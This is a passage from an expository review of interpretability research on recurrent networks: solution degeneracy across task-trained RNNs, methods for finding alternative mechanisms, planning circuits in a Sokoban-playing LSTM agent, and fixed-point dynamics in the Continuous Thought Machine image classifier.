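Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured how much networks differ after learning the same task equally well. They trained 3,400 tanh networks on four tasks: remembering bits, comparing two pulses across a delay, producing sine waves and tracking a position from speed and direction. In each condition, they trained 50 networks from different random starts and stopped training each one soon after its error fell to a fixed level.

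They compared the networks' behaviour, dynamics and weights. For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trials (or of the delay, in the comparison task) and measured how widely the errors spread. For dynamics, they averaged the DSA distance over all pairs of networks. For weights, they measured the distance between recurrent weight matrices after renumbering the units to make the matrices match as closely as possible.

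| Change | Differences in dynamics | Differences in weights | Differences in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Smaller | Larger | Smaller |
| Stronger feature learning | Smaller | Larger | Larger |
| More units | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
| Penalty favouring low rank or few connections | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |

More channels, a longer delay or a second quantity to report made a task harder. Harder tasks leave fewer workable dynamics, but they also move the weights further from their random starting values, which may be why different networks' weights end up further apart. Feature learning is the extent to which training reshapes a network's internal activity rather than relying on its initial random responses. Strengthening it made the networks' dynamics more alike during training but their errors on longer trials more varied, possibly because the networks fitted the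 training trials too closely.

The result for size applies to networks that do the same amount of feature learning. Larger networks normally do less, which can make their dynamics more varied, so Huang and colleagues scaled the weights and learning rates to keep the amount constant.

The measure of weight differences also counts differences that have no effect. In a tanh network, reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a unit only reverses the sign of its activity. Doing this to one unit of the two-unit network from the first section changes its two cross-connections from 0.5 to −0.5. The network still does the same job, but its measured distance from the original is 1.41, because renumbering the units can't undo a change of sign. So some of the measured spread in weights may come from sign changes like this one.

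Based on the results in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) recommend larger networks, penalties or harder tasks for researchers looking for a common mechanism, and smaller networks or weaker feature learning for those modelling differences between individuals. This is sensible, but networks trained to share a mechanism may share one that the task doesn't require.

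### Penalising the usual answer

To find other mechanisms, Qian and Pehlevan penalised networks for using the usual one. They trained a reference network, then a second network with an extra penalty if its activity could linearly predict the reference's activity. The penalty excluded the part of the activity that the readout uses, since two networks with the same outputs must agree there. Adding irrelevant activity to the old mechanism can make a network look different under CKA, but it doesn't avoid this penalty, because the network's activity can still predict the reference's. Qian and Pehlevan then trained a third network with penalties for resembling either of the first two.

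For comparison, they trained 40 ordinary networks per task, with ten random starts at each of four scales of initial weights. On a version of Mante's task, all 40 developed the usual line attractors. The first penalised network oscillated instead, and one could tell its two contexts apart by the shape of the trajectories but not by their location.

On the three-bit task, the first penalised network had no stable fixed point for any of the eight memories. The second had a fixed point at every corner of the cube, but all eight were unstable. The change made both networks' outputs slightly less clean than the reference network's.

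The ordinary networks usually did better under the training conditions. On an angle-memory task, however, the first penalised network did much better on the hardest trials, which had long delays and strong noise, and worse on trials with short delays. These differences are good evidence that the penalty produced a different mechanism, not just the old one in another form.

### A walk through weights that give the same outputs

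Huang, Ostrow and colleagues showed in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (September 2026) that gradually changing a trained network can also lead to different mechanisms. Their method searches for weight changes that hardly affect the outputs.

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, with a = b = 1. Raising both weights changes the output quickly. Raising a by 0.1 and lowering b by 0.1 gives a product of 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, almost the same as before. Then adjusting the weights slightly, to 1.1044 and 0.9054, brings the product back to 1.000. The number passed between the two multiplications has changed by about 10%, but the output hasn't. Repeating these two steps can take the weights far from where they started.

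In a real network, the same procedure has four steps:

1. Measure how far the outputs have moved from the original network's, using the average squared difference on a fixed set of inputs.
2. Find the flat directions, along which this difference barely grows. These are the eigenvectors with very small eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the difference's second derivatives with respect to the weights.
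3. Move the weights a little way along the flat directions, then take a few ordinary training steps that pull the outputs back to the original ones.
4. Find the flat directions again at the new weights, because they change along the way, and repeat.

The direction of travel can be random or chosen to meet a goal, such as increasing the CKA or DSA distance from the original network, as far as the flat directions allow.

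Huang and colleagues started from five networks, each with 64 tanh units and 4,611 parameters. All five had learned the three-bit task in the usual way, with eight stable fixed points at the corners of a cube. About 4,418 of the 4,611 directions in parameter space were flat, meaning that their eigenvalues were less than a thousandth of the largest. The outputs therefore constrained the weights surprisingly little.

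On random walks of 600 steps, a continuous surface with eight regions, one for each memory, replaced the eight fixed points. Between pulses the state kept drifting within its region, but mostly in directions that don't affect the readout, so the outputs stayed stable. All the networks compared from one starting point, including those along the walks, had an accuracy above 0.999.

After the random walks, the networks were only about as far from the original, by either CKA or DSA, as two ordinary training runs are from each other. A network can therefore lose every stable fixed point and still differ from the original by only a modest DSA distance, like those in the study of 3,400 networks.

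Walks with a larger target distance also changed the number of fixed points, and some of the resulting networks had weaknesses that didn't show up in the task. A network steered by CKA recovered less well when the researchers disturbed its hidden state. One steered by DSA gradually lost its memories during long periods without input. Weak pulses caused errors in the DSA-steered network and in one from a random walk before they affected the original.

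Training did not expose the faulty memory because long quiet periods were rare. Each channel received a pulse with a probability of 30% at every step, so the chance that a given channel stayed quiet for 20 steps was 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%. A network could therefore forget after 20 steps and lose almost no accuracy. The study of 2,880 networks per task used a task with the same name but a pulse probability of 5%. A channel would then stay quiet for 20 steps more than a third of the time, so networks had to remember pulses for much longer.

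The networks' outputs were also only approximately the same. Training had brought the squared error below 0.00005, but the walks allowed it to rise to 0.01, which means a typical error of 0.1 on outputs of +1 or −1. The outputs still almost always had the right sign, but a stricter limit might have ruled out some of the stranger networks.

Huang and colleagues trained the steered networks for another 8,000 steps to see whether the cube would return. The error fell, but the networks stayed close to where the walks had left them and kept their unusual properties. So ordinary training can settle at these solutions, though it rarely finds them from a random start.

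The method also has practical uses. Huang and colleagues cut one network from 64 units to 11 without losing accuracy by steering towards units with no outgoing influence. The smaller network is much easier to analyse, although it may not explain the original. They also applied the method to recurrent networks that guide simulated flies to the source of a smell. The original flies surged into the plume and swept back and forth when they lost it, while flies with altered networks followed the plume's edge. The altered flies earned about the same reward, and did better when the smell was sparse or the wind changed direction.

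### Why training keeps finding the same mechanisms

If so many solutions exist, something in the training must favour the standard ones, and a bias towards small weights is part of the explanation. For the linear memory networks described earlier, Qian and Pehlevan show that gradient descent from small initial weights leads to the same single persistent direction as optimising for small weights.

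A network that keeps the number in one direction and a long chain that amplifies a faint signal just before the answer both recall the number perfectly, but their activity and recurrent weights differ greatly. With 100 units and a delay of ten time constants, the single-direction network has a total squared activity over time of at least 27. The chain can reduce this to about 0.3, but its squared recurrent weights add up to more than 18,000, compared with about 0.9 for the single-direction network.

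The chain also amplifies noise. Qian and Pehlevan show that, in general, a network can't make both its activity and its sensitivity to noise arbitrarily small. When they optimised for both, robustness to noise combined with a moderate reduction in activity best reproduced the premotor cortex recordings, in which weak directions strongly affect behaviour. The same trends appeared in nonlinear networks.

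The learning method also affects how a network computes. Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, trained ReLU networks on the same decision tasks using either supervised learning, which gives the network the correct answer, or reinforcement learning, which gives it only a reward for its choices. They then held the evidence constant for a long time and looked at where the activity settled.

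Under supervised learning, the network nearly always settled at a fixed point. Under reinforcement learning, it often kept oscillating without exactly repeating, especially when the evidence was weak, while stable fixed points held the final choice. Starting with a wider range of initial weights made these oscillations much more common under reinforcement learning but made almost no difference under supervised learning. The reinforcement-trained networks also had groups of similar size for positive and negative evidence, whereas the groups in the supervised networks usually differed in size.

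This is convincing evidence that the two procedures lead to different dynamics. The evidence is less clear for Kononov and colleagues' suggestion that the oscillations help the network decide. They found that oscillations tend to accompany better performance, but the same training could produce both. A prolonged constant stimulus may also reveal oscillations that play little part in a short trial. Suppressing the oscillations during normal trials would test the suggestion more directly.

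### When to expect the standard mechanism

A network trained in the usual way on the three-bit task probably has eight stable fixed points, judging by thousands of training runs. This expectation rests on how the network was trained. Its test score adds almost no evidence, because networks without stable fixed points also score above 99.9%. The expectation is less reliable if the network learned from rewards, if its designers penalised activity, or if somebody altered it after training.

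The study of 3,400 networks found that training brings larger networks to more similar dynamics, yet larger networks probably also have more alternative solutions nearby. In image classifiers, Huang and Ostrow's team found that the share of flat directions grew with the width of the network. Large trained networks may therefore agree more because training tends to reach similar solutions than because few solutions exist. Evolution and learning in a brain may not lead to such similar solutions. The rats in Pagan's study, for example, varied far more than the thousand networks trained on the same kind of task.

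A few simple experiments can replace much of the guesswork about an individual network. One can leave the three-bit network without input for 1,000 steps, push its hidden state in random directions, and vary the strength of the pulses. A network that drifts harmlessly will keep its outputs, while one with a leaky memory will lose them. Neither result identifies the mechanism, since a drifting network can pass the same tests as one with fixed points. Telling those two apart requires checking whether the hidden state ever stops moving.

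## Larger networks that play Sokoban and classify images

A recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban has 1,285,125 parameters, about 3,000 times as many as the second-largest network that ARC could not fully explain. It is too large for exact methods, but researchers have worked out much of how it chooses its moves by looking for a testable procedure instead of a formula. A fixed-point search has produced a different kind of explanation for an image classifier with 4,096 neurons.

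### A network that learned to push boxes

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The levels used here have four boxes on a 10 × 10 board with walls around the edge.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues designed the network to see whether planning could emerge without built-in planning machinery (*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, 2019). It has three layers, each with 32 channels. A channel is a grid of numbers, one for each square of the board. The layers are LSTMs in which each unit receives input mainly from the 3 × 3 block of squares around it, through small tables of weights called kernels, which are the same at every square. Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times, and each pass is called a tick. The hidden state has 9,600 numbers (96 channels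 × 100 squares), and the LSTMs also carry a cell state of the same size.

The network learned by reinforcement learning, without a simulator for trying out moves. It earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box on a target, and lost 0.1 per move. Guez's version solved 99% of test levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained the version with 1,285,125 parameters in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). It solves 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of a harder set.

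When researchers showed the Sokoban network the same board for six extra steps before its first move, it solved 4.7% more of the harder levels, though performance dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. The extra steps helped most on levels with long solutions. On the levels that the network solved only with extra steps, it had put its first box on a target about four moves too early without them.

In training, the agent also learned to gain time by walking in a circle before touching a box. It often does this even though it loses points for every move. About 75% of these early circles disappeared when the researchers made the agent wait six steps first. All this looks like planning, but a large collection of learned rules of thumb might produce similar behaviour.

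### Reading a plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of the same design and looked for a plan inside it. For every square, they wanted to predict which direction the agent would next step onto it from, and which direction the next box would leave it in. Each prediction has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

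The researchers used linear probes, simple classifiers that score each possible answer with a weighted sum of numbers from the network, here the 32 cell-state values at that square in one layer. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the board, so the network must have computed much of the information itself. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, or 15 ticks, the probes' predictions became more accurate over that time.

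A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues edited the cell state. The weights that a probe uses to score an answer form a vector, and adding this vector at a square pushes the network towards representing that answer there. The researchers built two sets of 200 levels, each made from 25 designs in eight orientations. In the first set, the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes. In the second, a box could take a short or a long path to its target. The network normally chose the short path. The researchers added the "never" vector along the short path and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long path.

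| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's path: probe vectors | Box's path: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the network's actions depend on the information the probes decode. The random vectors are a rough baseline, since their success rates on the agent's path varied by more than 30 percentage points between sets.

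Hand-made levels are also an easy test. On difficult standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues edited their own network in 2024 and could redirect a box as intended only 49.3% of the time. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they counted success in any alternative direction that didn't obviously ruin the puzzle. With the probe for the agent's direction, the two rates were 7.1% and 20.7%.

### How the kernels build a path

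In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the 2024 network and found that many of them store planned moves directly, so the probes were more complicated than necessary. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will go right. They counted 59 such path channels: 20 for boxes, 10 for the agent and 29 that combine several directions. Of the other 37, eight mostly mark targets, eight hold the next move and 21 have no label.

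The same kernel applies at every square, so one small table of weights can act as a rule for the whole board. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and its target is on square 7, so the box must move right at each of squares 1 to 6. The board input first activates "box right" at square 1 and at square 6, next to the target. One kernel copies activity one square forwards and another copies it one square backwards. After one step, squares 1, 2, 5 and 6 are active. After two steps, all six are active and the path is complete, whereas extending it only from the box would take five steps.

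The trained network has forward and backward kernels for each direction, and weaker ones for turns, so a path tends to continue straight until something blocks it. Walls produce negative values, which the same kernels carry back along the path. These values erase the path and let an alternative route replace it.

Two directions may also compete for the same square, in which case each inhibits the other and only the stronger one stays active. When Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes and removed the weights between the competing directions, both routes stayed active. A separate group of long-term channels is not subject to this inhibition, so the network can store one push for now and a different push from the same square for later.

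To test the labels, the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, which lowered the solving rate by 57.6%. Erasing the same information from the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing it from 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. The researchers also tried to redirect the agent at 10,000 moments of play. Editing the box channels redirected it 86.3% of the time, and editing the agent channels did so 53.2% of the time. The agent channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but the test included moments when it was.

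They also tested the backtracking. In 512 levels, they found moments when a negative value seemed to erase the neighbouring part of a plan. They then made that value positive, which saved the plan 85.1% of the time in long-term channels but only 48.9% in short-term ones. Competition also produces negative values in the short-term channels, which may explain the difference. The evidence for backtracking is therefore much stronger for distant moves than for imminent ones.

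Four more training runs produced similar channels and kernels. Other designs also provide some evidence. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) applied Bush's probes to Sokoban networks that make only one pass through their layers per move. A four-layer network had a more complete plan at first, but a two-layer network caught up over the next few moves, and the two performed almost equally well.

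Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues could not find a place where the network stores the value of each plan, and tentatively concluded that it does not compare plans by value. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues argued that the strength of a path acts like a value, and on that basis called the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning.

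In one experiment on what path strength measures, the researchers started the network with two partial paths in its hidden state, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the path of length 13 over the one of length 7. When the longer path needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, it chose the shorter. So the network usually takes short paths because they connect first, and it does not seem to compare their lengths.

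### Where the stated algorithm runs out

This algorithm is unusually detailed for a network of this size and has good causal evidence, but it is incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues left 21 channels unlabelled, and they can't explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the whole plan. The algorithm doesn't give a formula for the 9,600 hidden values at a chosen step. It also can't be used to deduce the 99.3% solving rate, or to guarantee that the network will solve a puzzle it hasn't seen.

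A correct description in words can still give the wrong prediction, as tests on larger boards show. The kernels work on boards of any size, but the final layers only fit 10 × 10 boards, so in 2024 the researchers replaced those layers with a small readout. The network then solved simple zig-zag levels up to 15 × 15 but failed from 16 × 16 onwards, no matter how long it waited before moving. An algorithm that keeps extending paths until they meet should have solved these larger levels too.

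The 2025 analysis found the reason, which is that activity fades as a path gets longer. If it faded by 10% per square, 35% would remain after 10 squares and 4% after 30. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would turn the factor of 0.9 per square into 1.08, and the activity would no longer fade. In the real network, multiplying the kernels that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 solved zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25 and another test level up to 40 × 40. (The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix shows the plan stuck in a loop at that value, with chaotic activity elsewhere.)

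The repair is good evidence that these kernels do what the researchers think. But predicting where the network fails requires knowing the rate of fading as well as the algorithm.

### A classifier that follows a moving fixed point

The Continuous Thought Machine spends 50 ticks on a single image. Darlow, Regan and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Thought Machines*, built it to make the timing of neurons part of the computation. A conventional image network first turns the picture into 196 lists of features, which stay fixed. Each tick then has four steps:

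1. An attention step takes a weighted mix of the features, with the weights set by a list of numbers called the query.
2. A shared layer combines this mix with the current values of the 4,096 neurons.
3. Each neuron has its own small network, which turns the recent history of that neuron's input into its next value.
4. For thousands of pairs of neurons, a memory updates the running average of the product of their values. The prediction and the next query are both weighted sums of these averages.

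The model correctly classifies 72.47% of images in the ImageNet test, which has 1,000 classes. This is well below the accuracy of the best classifiers. Darlow and colleagues also saw slow waves of activity travelling across the neurons, but did not assign them a function.

The memory changes the update rule at every tick. In *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, Thomas Hannagan therefore froze the memory and the neurons' input histories at one tick and applied the update repeatedly. In 3,055 of 3,072 cases, the state stopped changing, which means it had reached a fixed point. The fixed points for successive ticks form the fixed-point curve. Hannagan also restarted the frozen update 3,456 times from random states and from the states of other images. Every run reached the fixed point already found for that tick, so each tick appears to have a single basin of attraction.

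The real state is on average 5.9 units from the previous tick's fixed point and 41.4 from the current one. A calculation in one variable gives almost the same numbers. Suppose each tick removes 85% of the distance to the fixed point, consistent with the typical eigenvalue of 0.15 given earlier, and the fixed point then moves by its typical 37 units. In steady motion, the distance d left after each tick satisfies d = 0.15(d + 37), so d is about 6.5 and the distance to the new fixed point is about 43.5. Untrained versions of the network also attract the state strongly, so the fixed point's path is more informative than the strength of the attraction.

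The network's state follows much the same curve for every image. This shared curve accounts for 66% of the variance in the fixed points, differences between classes for 10.5%, and differences between individual images for 24%. An image's class shifts the state sideways from the curve. A linear probe given only the first fixed point identified the correct class, out of 50, 82% of the time. The curve also explains the travelling waves, because different neurons peak at different places along it.

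Hannagan could predict where the network would look next by adding the average change for that tick to the current query. The predicted attention map had a similarity of 0.996 to the real one, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.948 when the query was assumed not to change. Swapping queries between images at every tick lowered accuracy only from 72.3% to 67.5%, while keeping the first query throughout lowered it to 48.0%. The network thus follows a viewing schedule that is largely the same for all images. The schedule does not cause the curve, though, since 97% of the fixed point's motion remained when the query was constant.

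Predicting the class still requires running the network, and so does finding the curve, because each fixed point depends on a memory built up during the run. The curve therefore can't replace the run as a reduced equation would. Hannagan does not establish what determines the curve's shape, and the main results come from one trained network on one task.

### Running longer, and unfamiliar inputs

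Under the Sokoban network's algorithm, extra ticks should help as long as a path is incomplete. This fits the gain from six extra steps and the larger gain on levels with long solutions. The algorithm doesn't explain why performance drops slightly after 16 steps.

For the image classifier, the geometry implies that if the memory is frozen, typically only about 0.3% of a small displacement would remain after three ticks, though some displacements first grow about threefold. With the memory running, the state's movement per tick had not shrunk by tick 50, so the state would probably keep moving in a longer run. The classifier's prediction should change less and less, because it depends on an average in which the latest tick has a weight of 1/50 at tick 50 and 1/100 at tick 100.

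We can't tell from the geometry whether the settled answer would be right. Hannagan held the state still after tick 4 and let the memory keep averaging it. The network became more certain than usual, but its accuracy at the last tick fell from 73% to 28%.

In other recurrent models, too, a settled state does not reliably indicate an accurate answer. *Learning to Stop Overthinking at Test Time* (2025) describes a network whose state almost stopped changing after about 20 iterations while its loss on corrupted data grew. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly could solve harder problems than those in training by running for more iterations, but too many iterations worsened their performance.

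Mazes allow a more direct comparison of the two kinds of explanation on unfamiliar inputs. One network in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) had approximately learned dead-end filling, which repeatedly blocks squares with only one open neighbour until only the route is left. This method can't remove loops because they have no dead ends, and the network failed on mazes with loops, as expected. But it also failed when the starting square was not a dead end, which dead-end filling does not explain. Whether a network settled at a fixed point or in a cycle made no apparent difference to its performance.

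An algorithm is therefore more useful than a fixed-point curve for predicting which unfamiliar inputs will cause mistakes, as long as the network follows that algorithm. The curve suggests that the Continuous Thought Machine would attend to the parts of an unusual photograph in roughly the usual order, with its state one tick behind a moving target, but it doesn't indicate which class the network would choose.

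The Sokoban repair required knowing the network's algorithm, to find the weights that extend a path, and how activity fades over distance, to see why those weights needed to be stronger. Because the board stays constant while the network waits, a fixed-point search could also show whether the hidden state settles once a plan is complete, and whether the drop in performance after 16 steps begins with the state drifting away from a good plan.
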